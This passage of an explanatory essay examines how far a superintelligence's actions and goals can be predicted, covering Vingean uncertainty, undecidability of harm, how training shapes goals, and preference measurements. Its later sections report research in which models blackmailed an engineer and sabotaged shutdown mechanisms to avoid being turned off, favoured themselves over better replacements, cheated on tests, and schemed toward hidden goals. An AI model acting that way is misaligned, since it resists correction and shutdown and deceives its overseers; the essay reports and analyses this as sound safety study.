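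Several critics thought that "unknowable" went too far. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp more intelligent minds at least in general terms. Replying to his critics, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he also offered a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

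Bostrom went further and made predictions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes him as reasonably confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who thought people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital, a reference website he contributed to, calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

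The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. By building a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew it would try to win.

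### What a chess rating predicts

Chess ratings put a number on this confidence about results. In the Elo system, a player's expected score in one game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and an advantage of 800 points raises it to 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can then expect to get about one point from a hundred games.

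The ratings come entirely from past results, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make this prediction. Predicting the moves is far harder. If an observer could guess each of the stronger player's moves with 90% accuracy, which is generous, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. At 50% accuracy, it would be less than one in a trillion.

The prediction about the result also depends on the stronger player wanting to win. The player might instead be trying to lose, perhaps to please a child. If the observer thinks the two goals are equally likely, and that the player would be just as good at losing as at winning, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as in a game between equals. The observer therefore can't use an 800-point advantage to predict the result without some knowledge of the player's goal.

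Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show what the observer does know. On each turn, the observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. The observer can always give honest probabilities, for example by assigning each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities.

The observer assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason, the observer should suspect a trap, whereas RandomBlue has probably just blundered if it does the same. The observer's belief that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win therefore contains information that the probabilities leave out. This belief is useful only because the observer can't calculate how the whole game will go.

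Chess is a favourable case for this reasoning. In a very simple game, the moves are predictable too. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, in which even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. Outside games, results may be hard to predict because no amount of intelligence gives full control over them. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict where the ball would go next.

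A pinball player with good flippers doesn't need to predict 12 bounces, because the player can correct the ball's path along the way. Confidence in an agent's results is therefore more reasonable if the agent can keep watching and adjusting than if it has to commit itself once, for example by launching a probe that it can never contact again.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the argument about chess into a proof about superintelligence. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. That is impossible, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

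This rules out predicting all of a superintelligence's decisions, but not predicting some of them. Someone can foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance, and he himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

In some situations, a much less intelligent person could predict an agent's every decision. A chess player in check may have only one legal move, which a beginner can find as easily as a champion. If a superintelligence wanted only to shut down and had an unguarded switch in front of it, an observer could predict everything it would ever do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* excludes such cases by limiting its claim to domains too complicated for perfect play.

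Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's behaviour will surprise a predictor in proportion to the difference in intelligence between them. The agent at the switch is an exception because it is far more intelligent than the observer but does nothing surprising. Conversely, Arbital notes that a system less competent than a human overall might still be unpredictable if it searches among options that humans find hard to handle. So if people can't predict a machine, that is weak evidence that it is smarter than they are.

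The proof also applies only to observers with limited time and skill. Arbital says that the programmers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its moves "without machine aid". A reader of the page asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle someone could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one minute per position, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations.

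The person with the pencil would choose the same moves as Deep Blue but would not be as good at chess. She could follow every instruction without understanding why a move was strong, and she would run out of time in every game. Someone could therefore make the same decisions as a superintelligence without being as intelligent, unless intelligence has nothing to do with speed or understanding. Vinge's example of the dog supports this, since running a dog's mind faster would not make it understand what humans understand. Similarly, a human who worked slowly through the program of a strongly superhuman mind might not understand that mind.

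Yampolskiy could reply that working through a program is running it, not predicting it. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) defines prediction as knowing a shortcut to the outcome, and argues that there are too few shortcuts for most processes to have one. This definition makes Yampolskiy's conclusion much more plausible, because people probably have no shortcut to most of a superintelligence's decisions. They may still have a shortcut to the results, though. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a large scale even though their details have to be simulated step by step.

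Running a superintelligence's program would also be a poor way to predict it in practice. A complete run at a useful speed would itself be a superintelligence, with all the dangers of the original. The run would also need the same information as the original, including new information about a world that the original's actions were changing.

### Why no general test for harm exists

The theory of computation limits prediction however fast an observer's computers are. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a question known as the halting problem. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used Turing's result to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm humans.

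A procedure that could tell whether any given program will do harm could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so testing it for harm would reveal whether T stops.

For example, T might check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have failed for centuries to determine whether such a number exists. A robot programmed to attack the nearest person once this search ended would be dangerous only if the number existed, so a perfect test for harm would have to settle that question.

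The argument also applies to behaviour other than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces a proof that uses the same method, constructing a program that runs T first and shows the relevant behaviour only if T stops. That behaviour could be erasing itself or starting to collect stars, so no general procedure can identify all the programs that will do either.

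However, we can still know how some programs will behave. It is easy to prove that a program that prints a greeting and stops will not harm anyone. We can also find out whether a program will erase itself within its first million steps on a given input by running it in isolation for that many steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, which are programs of a fixed, very small size that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states still resisted analysis. Mathematicians settled the five-state case in 2024, confirming the existing champion, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. No general procedure exists for busy beavers either, but people found the answers for particular programs by studying them for long enough. This took decades even for such small programs, which also shows how hard it might be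 to analyse a superintelligence.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that designers should build machines whose good behaviour they can prove, instead of building arbitrary machines and testing them afterwards. Designers could start with a few components that provably have the right property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would give them an unlimited number of safe designs.

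It is useful to know that a program will always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always does, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation. If its input also has a fixed length, someone could in principle check its output for every input. But an input of only 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2³²⁰ possible versions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The designers would then have to write a program that can recognise bad outputs, which may be the hardest part.

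If the network is put in a loop so that it can act repeatedly, the loop might never end. A judge that checks one output at a time might also miss harm that results from a long series of them. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps, after which the system has to enter a final state that it can't leave. This would guarantee that the program ends, but whatever it started might continue. For example, a superintelligence could use its last few steps to launch a second program without a limit, unless the judge detected this.

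Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply that people can analyse restricted kinds of programs. They agree that this works for applications such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. They may well be right that a machine simple enough to analyse completely would be too limited to cure epidemics or end poverty, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from their theorem.

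An agent that can run any program can still be partly predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with pencil, paper and eraser is in effect a universal machine. No general procedure can therefore determine what such a man would do under every possible set of instructions. Yet drivers predict one another well enough to share a road, because they know something about what the others want.

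### Ending itself or tending the stars

Greater ability makes an agent more likely to get what it wants, but an observer still has to know what that is to predict the result. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent wants to end itself. After learning that the agent is superintelligent, the observer should still think there is about a 10% chance that it will end itself, because the extra ability would make it better at surviving as well as at ending itself. Similarly, knowing that an agent is superintelligent doesn't tell an observer whether it wants to prevent heat death. Even if it does, it will fail if physics makes heat death unavoidable, however much more capable it is than humans.

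Even an observer who knew an agent's goal might not be able to predict whether it would destroy itself, because for many agents self-destruction would be a means and not the result. If the reserve manager is competent, an observer can predict that many species will survive. But whether the manager survives depends on whether it can repair itself and what its makers would replace it with, and the manager could judge both much better than the observer. If an agent seeks shutdown, the shutdown is the result and is easy to predict. But the observer doesn't know how the agent will bring it about, which is why manipulation and threats are such a serious worry.

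Cosmic projects are also hard to predict when they are only a means to an agent's goal. If an agent's final goal is to keep stars burning, an observer can expect them to burn for longer than they otherwise would. But for a chess robot that never discounts future wins, keeping stars burning is only one possible way to get more games. If it found a better source of energy, it might let them burn out, and even an observer who knew its goal perfectly might not foresee this.

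Some means are easier to predict because they help with many goals. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that its makers were intelligent and that the cables were for carrying power, without knowing what the power was for. Astronomers who saw stars in a distant galaxy moving together in an orderly way might also suspect that someone was collecting fuel, without knowing whether it was for preventing heat death or playing chess.

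An observer would face a similar puzzle if the superintelligent reserve manager erased itself without warning. If it was working properly and wanted the reserve's species to survive, the erasure would be like Deep Blue giving up its queen, and the observer should expect the species to do better than they otherwise would have. If it had malfunctioned, the erasure would be more like one of RandomBlue's blunders. Or the manager might never have cared about the species. The erasure would look the same in each case, so the observer would need other evidence about what the manager had wanted.

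## How far an agent's goals can be predicted

An observer trying to find out what the reserve manager had wanted could start with where its goals came from. In 2012, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's motivation could be predicted from what its designers intended, from the human mind they copied, if there was one, or from what would be useful to agents with almost any goal. He imagined designers who either engineer an agent's goals or copy a brain. Developers now shape their most capable systems mainly through training, which weakens all three kinds of prediction.

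### What the makers wanted

If designers can reliably give an agent a lasting goal, anyone who knows who will build it and what the builders will want can predict its goal before it exists. Self-destruction then looks unlikely, because few people would pay for a machine that erases itself, except those who adopt a proposal like Goldstein and Robinson's. A cosmic goal also looks unlikely unless the builders want one, as Musk did, or give the agent an ordinary goal and forget to set an end date.

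This reasoning fails if the makers can't put the goal they want into the machine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow modern AI instead of engineering it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without understanding DNA. Even a biologist with someone's whole DNA sequence could hardly predict that person's behaviour, and engineers know less about how a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

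Developers can learn from earlier models what a training method tends to produce, just as gardeners know from experience that tomato seeds produce tomatoes. That experience is less useful for predicting a superintelligence's goals, because nobody has trained one.

### What an agent inherits

Bostrom's second kind of prediction applies to a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original person's motivations even after becoming superintelligent. He warns that copying or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt its goals. Most people want to go on living, and few would give up much to postpone the heat death of the universe, so a faithful copy would probably not destroy itself or set out to save the universe. But people's desires also depend on what they can do, so someone who could live for a billion years might start to care about the universe's distant future.

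Language models inherit something from people because they first learn by predicting human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns from this writing to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, an observer can predict much of what the assistant will do by asking what sort of character would behave as it did in training.

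The theory explains some surprising results. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also expressed a wish to harm people. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. A character who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while one who writes insecure code when asked is only following instructions.

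On this theory, an assistant could also inherit strange goals from fiction, including cosmic goals from stories meant to warn about them. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 an unfinished thought about hiding its secret goal, the model gave making paperclips as the goal. They find it extremely implausible that its training as an assistant had encouraged this goal, and think the goal came from stories about dangerous AI, which often use it. Completing a sentence about a goal is very different from pursuing it, however. Stories contain few machines that are comfortable with being turned off, so Marks and colleagues recommend adding such characters to the training data.

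It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing the result of a coin toss. Heads meant that the user would ask the assistant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant that the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words. The version without assistant training usually gave the two results about equal chances in tests of this kind. So the assistant's preferences, or something resembling them, can affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

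Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after the first stage could give a model goals that belong to no character. Networks that learn chess only through practice show that a system can pursue a goal without imitating humans. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when this later training grew substantially. But the theory is about assistants that talk to people, and a superintelligence that spent its training running factories might have inherited much less from us.

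### What helps with most goals

Instrumental convergence helps an observer predict an agent's behavior even without knowing its makers or ancestry. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because smarter agents are more likely to notice what would help them. It predicts that most agents will try to survive, as well as expansion into space, which can look like a cosmic goal.

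Expansion could be worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its home planet. It would need to build only one successful self-copying probe, whose copies could gradually settle much of the observable universe if nobody else lived there. The agent could use the extra resources to defend the planet or to calculate better ways of running it. If the reserve manager wanted to protect its frogs as well as possible, it might therefore collect stars for their resources.

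Discounting does not necessarily stop expansion either. A chess robot that discounts at 1% a year can ignore heat death, but it may still have reason to expand. Suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 3 units a century later. At launch, the return is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1 units, so the probe is worth sending. A probe launched a million years from now is also worth sending, because discounting shrinks the resources used and the return by the same proportion. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that expansion need never stop being worthwhile for an agent.

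Bostrom warns, however, that the argument may change if the agent has rivals, since they might already have claimed everything within reach. If the agent suspects it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence, its priorities might depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in.

The argument assumes that an agent has a goal that extends into the future and plans competently to achieve it, which may not be true of trained systems. Training on short tasks might instead produce habits that work well in those tasks but don't amount to a lasting goal. There would then be little basis for predicting either that the system would try to survive or that it would destroy itself.

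### Goals that stop making sense

An agent's goal might change even after someone has predicted it correctly. Tegmark points out that people often change their goals as they learn, and sees hints that more intelligent people do so more readily. He imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later reaches a complete scientific understanding of people and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal based on our present understanding might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

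The machine's next actions depend on how certain it is that souls don't exist. Suppose it still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they do. If its utility is 0 in a world without souls, the expected utility of every plan is a millionth of what it was before. The ranking of the plans doesn't change, so the machine keeps encouraging church attendance. But if it also has the goal of playing chess, it will now spend nearly all its time on chess. It would be indifferent between all plans, including destroying itself, only if it had no other goals and was certain that souls don't exist.

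De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the less drastic case of a goal that needs translating because the agent's ontology, its picture of what the world contains, has changed. Suppose an agent learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means. Even the physical goals that Tegmark trusts to stay well defined might therefore need translating. Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they made this switch, so a translation may well exist.

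De Blanc tried to find translations mathematically. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. De Blanc's program looked for a way to match each new position with the old ones, and each old position with the new ones, so that both models of the corridor would predict equally well what the agent sees and the effects of moving left or right.

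The program matched the new ends with the old ends, and the new middle position with the second and third old positions, with a probability of about one half each. This preserves the original goal perfectly, because the new right-hand end has a utility of 1 and every other position has 0. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would still go there, since that position would have a utility of 1 in the new corridor. But the translation would also give a utility of about 0.5 to the middle, a position the agent had never considered.

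De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world. It still shows that an agent can need a rule for translating its goal, and that its designers may not have supplied one. For example, an agent that wants to end itself might learn that thousands of copies of it exist, and would have to decide whether "itself" includes them. An agent that wants to preserve life forever might have to decide whether a simulated frog is alive.

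An agent has a reason to preserve its goals. Tegmark compares this to refusing a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill the people you love. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that an AI repairing itself will go by its current idea of what counts as a flaw. Salib's argument that an AI might refuse to build a successor also relies on the AI's motive to preserve its goals.

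This is a good reply to the worry that a smarter agent will get bored with its goal. It doesn't help with the corridor, where the agent wants to keep its goal but has to decide what keeping it would mean. Bostrom also lists exceptions, in which an agent might change its final goals. It might do so to win the trust of partners who can inspect it, or because it has a final goal of becoming a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part was very unlikely to matter.

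People often let their goals drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that people even consider arguments for changing goals that had seemed final. A trained system might also not know exactly what its goals are. If nobody wrote them down, it may have to discover them by examining itself, and its conclusions could depend on how it does that.

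Tegmark's other example is contraception. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but once they understood this they felt no loyalty to it, and a machine might likewise disregard the goal its makers programmed. The comparison is slightly misleading, because spreading their genes was never people's goal. They wanted sex and sweet food, and still do. The example is better evidence that selection can fail to produce the goal it selects for.

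### What training selects

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution in this way. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily but led their descendants to invent Oreos. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson paraphrases the argument in their book that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or peacocks would like giant tails. A machine whose training rewarded cheerful replies from users might likewise come to prefer something that no user has ever done. According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly won't match ours.

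Whether that is right depends on how much detail the prediction needs. Someone who studied early humans couldn't have foreseen Oreos, but might have guessed that their descendants would seek out sweet and fatty food. The comparison with evolution also leaves out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a desire, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about what people value by the time its makers train it to be helpful. Training could turn that knowledge into values the model holds, but it might not.

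Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a strong reason to doubt detailed forecasts of a trained superintelligence's final goal, including forecasts that it will want to save the universe. It gives less support to their claim that the goal will almost certainly be bad for us. Being unable to predict the goal does not show that it will be bad, so that claim needs a further argument about how few possible goals would be good for us and how training affects the chance of getting one of them.

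Mallen and Shlegeris took a more optimistic view of prediction in December 2025, when they proposed the behavioural selection model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the basic question is which patterns of thought do most to cause their own selection through the actions they produce in training. Those patterns are the most likely to control the system once people are using it.

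The post describes three kinds of pattern that could succeed. A fitness-seeker wants influence after training, or something closely linked to it such as reward, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. A kludge combines narrower aims that happen to work in training, such as flattering users or writing code that gives the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem.

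All three would do the same things in training, because each does whatever training selects, but they could behave very differently afterwards. If a system cheated on tests because it was pursuing reward, a more capable version might manipulate people to get it. If the cheating was one habit in a kludge, we would have much less reason to expect the system to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training.

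The model narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would destroy itself or pursue cosmic goals. A fitness-seeker would normally avoid ending itself, because it would then have no further influence. A kludge would probably have no cosmic project. A schemer might have one, but the model gives almost no basis for predicting which, because any long-term goal would motivate the same good behaviour in training. A schemer's final goal could even be to end itself in some particular way that its training didn't allow.

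According to the post, the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which might be the most important influence on them. The post also predicts that AIs will influence one another's motives, as people do through culture, once they can think coherently for long enough. The model may therefore be most useful for the systems of the next few years and least useful for a superintelligence that has had a long time to think.

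### Preferences that fit together

Researchers can ask existing models what they prefer and check whether the answers are consistent, rather than guess. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and made each model choose one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders because a model might favour whichever came first.

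They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and calculated the chance that a model would choose x over y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the number in the brackets into a probability using a bell curve. If x is better than y by 1 on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

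A utility function described the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. The researchers also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, as in Omohundro's example of an agent that drives in circles between three cities. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The value these models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as it would be for an agent that maximises expected utility.

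Consistent answers might not affect what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many choices unexplained and tests only what models say they would do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that values are too complex and too implicit for any utility function to capture. Mazeika and colleagues' results are evidence against that claim only for short written choices, which are the easiest case.

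Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models disliked descriptions of futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits the argument that agents will try to preserve their goals, but they stress that it does not show that the models actively resist such changes.

They also asked the models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than an exponential one. The difference becomes enormous over long periods. If two agents both discount next year by about 1%, a benefit 10,000 years away counts for practically nothing to the exponential discounter, but the hyperbolic one might still give it about 1% of its present weight. The hyperbolic discounter could therefore care about heat death if enough was at stake. But choices about hypothetical payments over five years don't justify inferring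 a cosmic goal, and humans, who also tend to discount hyperbolically, mostly ignore heat death.

The larger models' preferences also resembled one another more closely, probably because their makers trained them on overlapping text. An observer might therefore learn something about a new model by studying an older one. But this kind of prediction relies on measurement, so it works only after someone has built a fairly similar system whose answers reflect its actual preferences.

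### Errors that don't

A system with consistent preferences may still be bad at acting on them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

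incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. A model can be more incoherent in this sense and still be more accurate. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is bias² and 0.10 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.25. A larger model with 0.05 of each has a quarter of the error but an incoherence of 0.5.

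Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent. When asked an open question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

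In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

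Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would fail. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training goals for them were sound. They accept that if developers train a system for the wrong thing, bias could dominate as other errors shrink. The models also date from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer systems that can work on much longer tasks.

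An agent with a stable goal can also make inconsistent errors. A poor chess player may lose every game in a different way but still want to win each one. Hägele and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who measured models' preferences using single-letter answers. A model could have stable preferences and still carry out long plans erratically.

If a superintelligence did remain erratic, even its results would be hard to predict, and under Vingean uncertainty those are supposed to be the predictable part. It might erase itself by mistake, which would not be deliberate self-destruction. Cosmic projects would suffer most, since they need an agent to keep to one purpose for a very long time. An agent with a 1% chance each year of abandoning its project for good would have only about one chance in 23,000 of still working on it after 1,000 years.

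Such an agent could make fewer errors by checking its decisions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. If three copies of an agent voted each year on whether to continue, and each had an independent 1% chance of a lapse, the majority would go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The agent would have to hold the vote before acting, because it often can't undo actions in the real world. A superintelligence that wanted to finish a long project would have good reason to arrange such checks, which would take few resources compared with the project.

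### Agents that end themselves don't last

The behavioural selection model suggests that, eventually, most of the machines that remain will be ones that don't destroy themselves, whatever proportion of the first machines did. If a machine erases itself soon after its makers turn it on, they will treat this as a fault and build another, and they will keep the machines that continue working.

Suppose that 30% of designs would erase themselves in their first week. If the makers replace each failure with a new design that has the same 30% chance of failing, the proportion of places without a working machine falls to 9% after one round of replacement and to less than 1% after three. The makers don't need to understand what went wrong, though the proportion will fall faster if they learn from the failures.

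*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI does not value survival or growth at the expense of others, because it lacks the drive to maintain itself that living things need to exist. AI may lack this drive, but the selection argument doesn't depend on it. Makers who discard machines that stop working will be left with machines that keep working, and some of these may do so out of habit or to finish a task. Makers also discard machines that visibly refuse to be turned off, so selection might favour machines that neither end themselves nor object when someone else ends them.

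Selection can act only on what a machine does while its makers can replace it. It would not remove an agent that would end itself after finishing a thousand-year task, or after accepting a moral argument that nobody had yet put to it. Selection also fails if the first agent does so much damage in ending itself that nobody can build another, or if it prevents its makers from trying again. An agent that foresees its replacement may also decide to continue for that reason, as the reserve manager did, in which case its good record is little evidence of what it would do if its makers were gone.

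The argument is even less useful for predicting cosmic goals, because no training task lets a machine decide what to do with a galaxy. A machine that would leave distant stars alone and one that would collect them all might therefore behave identically until they could reach those stars, and their makers would have no reason to prefer either one.

### What ignorance supports

The selection argument shows why we shouldn't be reassured by not knowing what a superintelligence would want. It might want to destroy itself, but its makers could then keep trying until they built one that lasted. Suppose that 90% of possible designs would end themselves harmlessly, 5% would be useful and 5% would be disastrous. The first one to last would have a 50% chance of being disastrous. If 99% of designs would end themselves and the rest were divided equally, the chance would still be 50%, but reaching a design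 that lasted would take about 100 attempts on average instead of 10.

The delay could be valuable if the makers used it to learn, or if they gave up. But self-destruction would make the lasting machine safer only if disastrous designs ended themselves more often than useful ones. If half of the disastrous designs in the first example ended themselves before doing harm, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 33%. Goldstein and Robinson's tripwire is an attempt to create such a difference. Ignorance about an agent's goals gives no reason to expect that difference to arise by itself.

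Expecting a particular cosmic goal because an agent's goals are unknown is equally unjustified. An observer with no evidence might say that an agent either wants to prevent heat death or doesn't, and give each possibility 50%. Another might list four possibilities (preventing heat death, creating new universes, computing as much as possible, and having no cosmic goal) and give each 25%. Their estimates for heat death differ only because they divided up the possibilities differently, so neither estimate is evidence about the agent's goals.

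Expansion into space is an easier prediction to defend, because it would serve many goals and the observer doesn't have to guess which one the agent has. The prediction still depends on the agent planning far ahead, wanting more than it can get at home and having no strong objection to expanding. Evidence about how its makers trained it could bear on each condition. For example, someone who knew that training had rewarded only short tasks with fixed deadlines would have some reason to expect less expansion, but couldn't rule it out.

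## What current AI models do when their own end is at stake

Tests of existing AI models can show whether self-preservation appears at all in systems that get their goals from training, and whether it appears for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave. These tests can't show what a superintelligence would do, because no existing model greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

### Blackmail and sabotage

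In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested sixteen language models in fictional workplaces. The models faced imminent shutdown and had access to compromising information about the engineer responsible. According to Mao's summary of the study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs when the researchers closed off ethical ways of preventing the shutdown. Because the researchers designed the situation to leave few alternatives, this figure does not estimate how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

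Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown to finish a task. The models worked on a series of easy maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Across more than 100,000 trials, several of the 13 models tested, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Mao reports sabotage rates of up to 97% in some conditions, even when the models were explicitly told not to interfere.

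### Judging a replacement from both sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) measured models' judgment instead of their actions. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gives the test scores of an installed system and of a proposed replacement, which scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model decides twice whether to upgrade, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it favours whichever system it is playing. A model that went only by the scores would give the same answer both times and have a rate of 0%.

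Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. When playing the installed system, they often objected to switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement. The effect was strongest when the two systems' scores were close.

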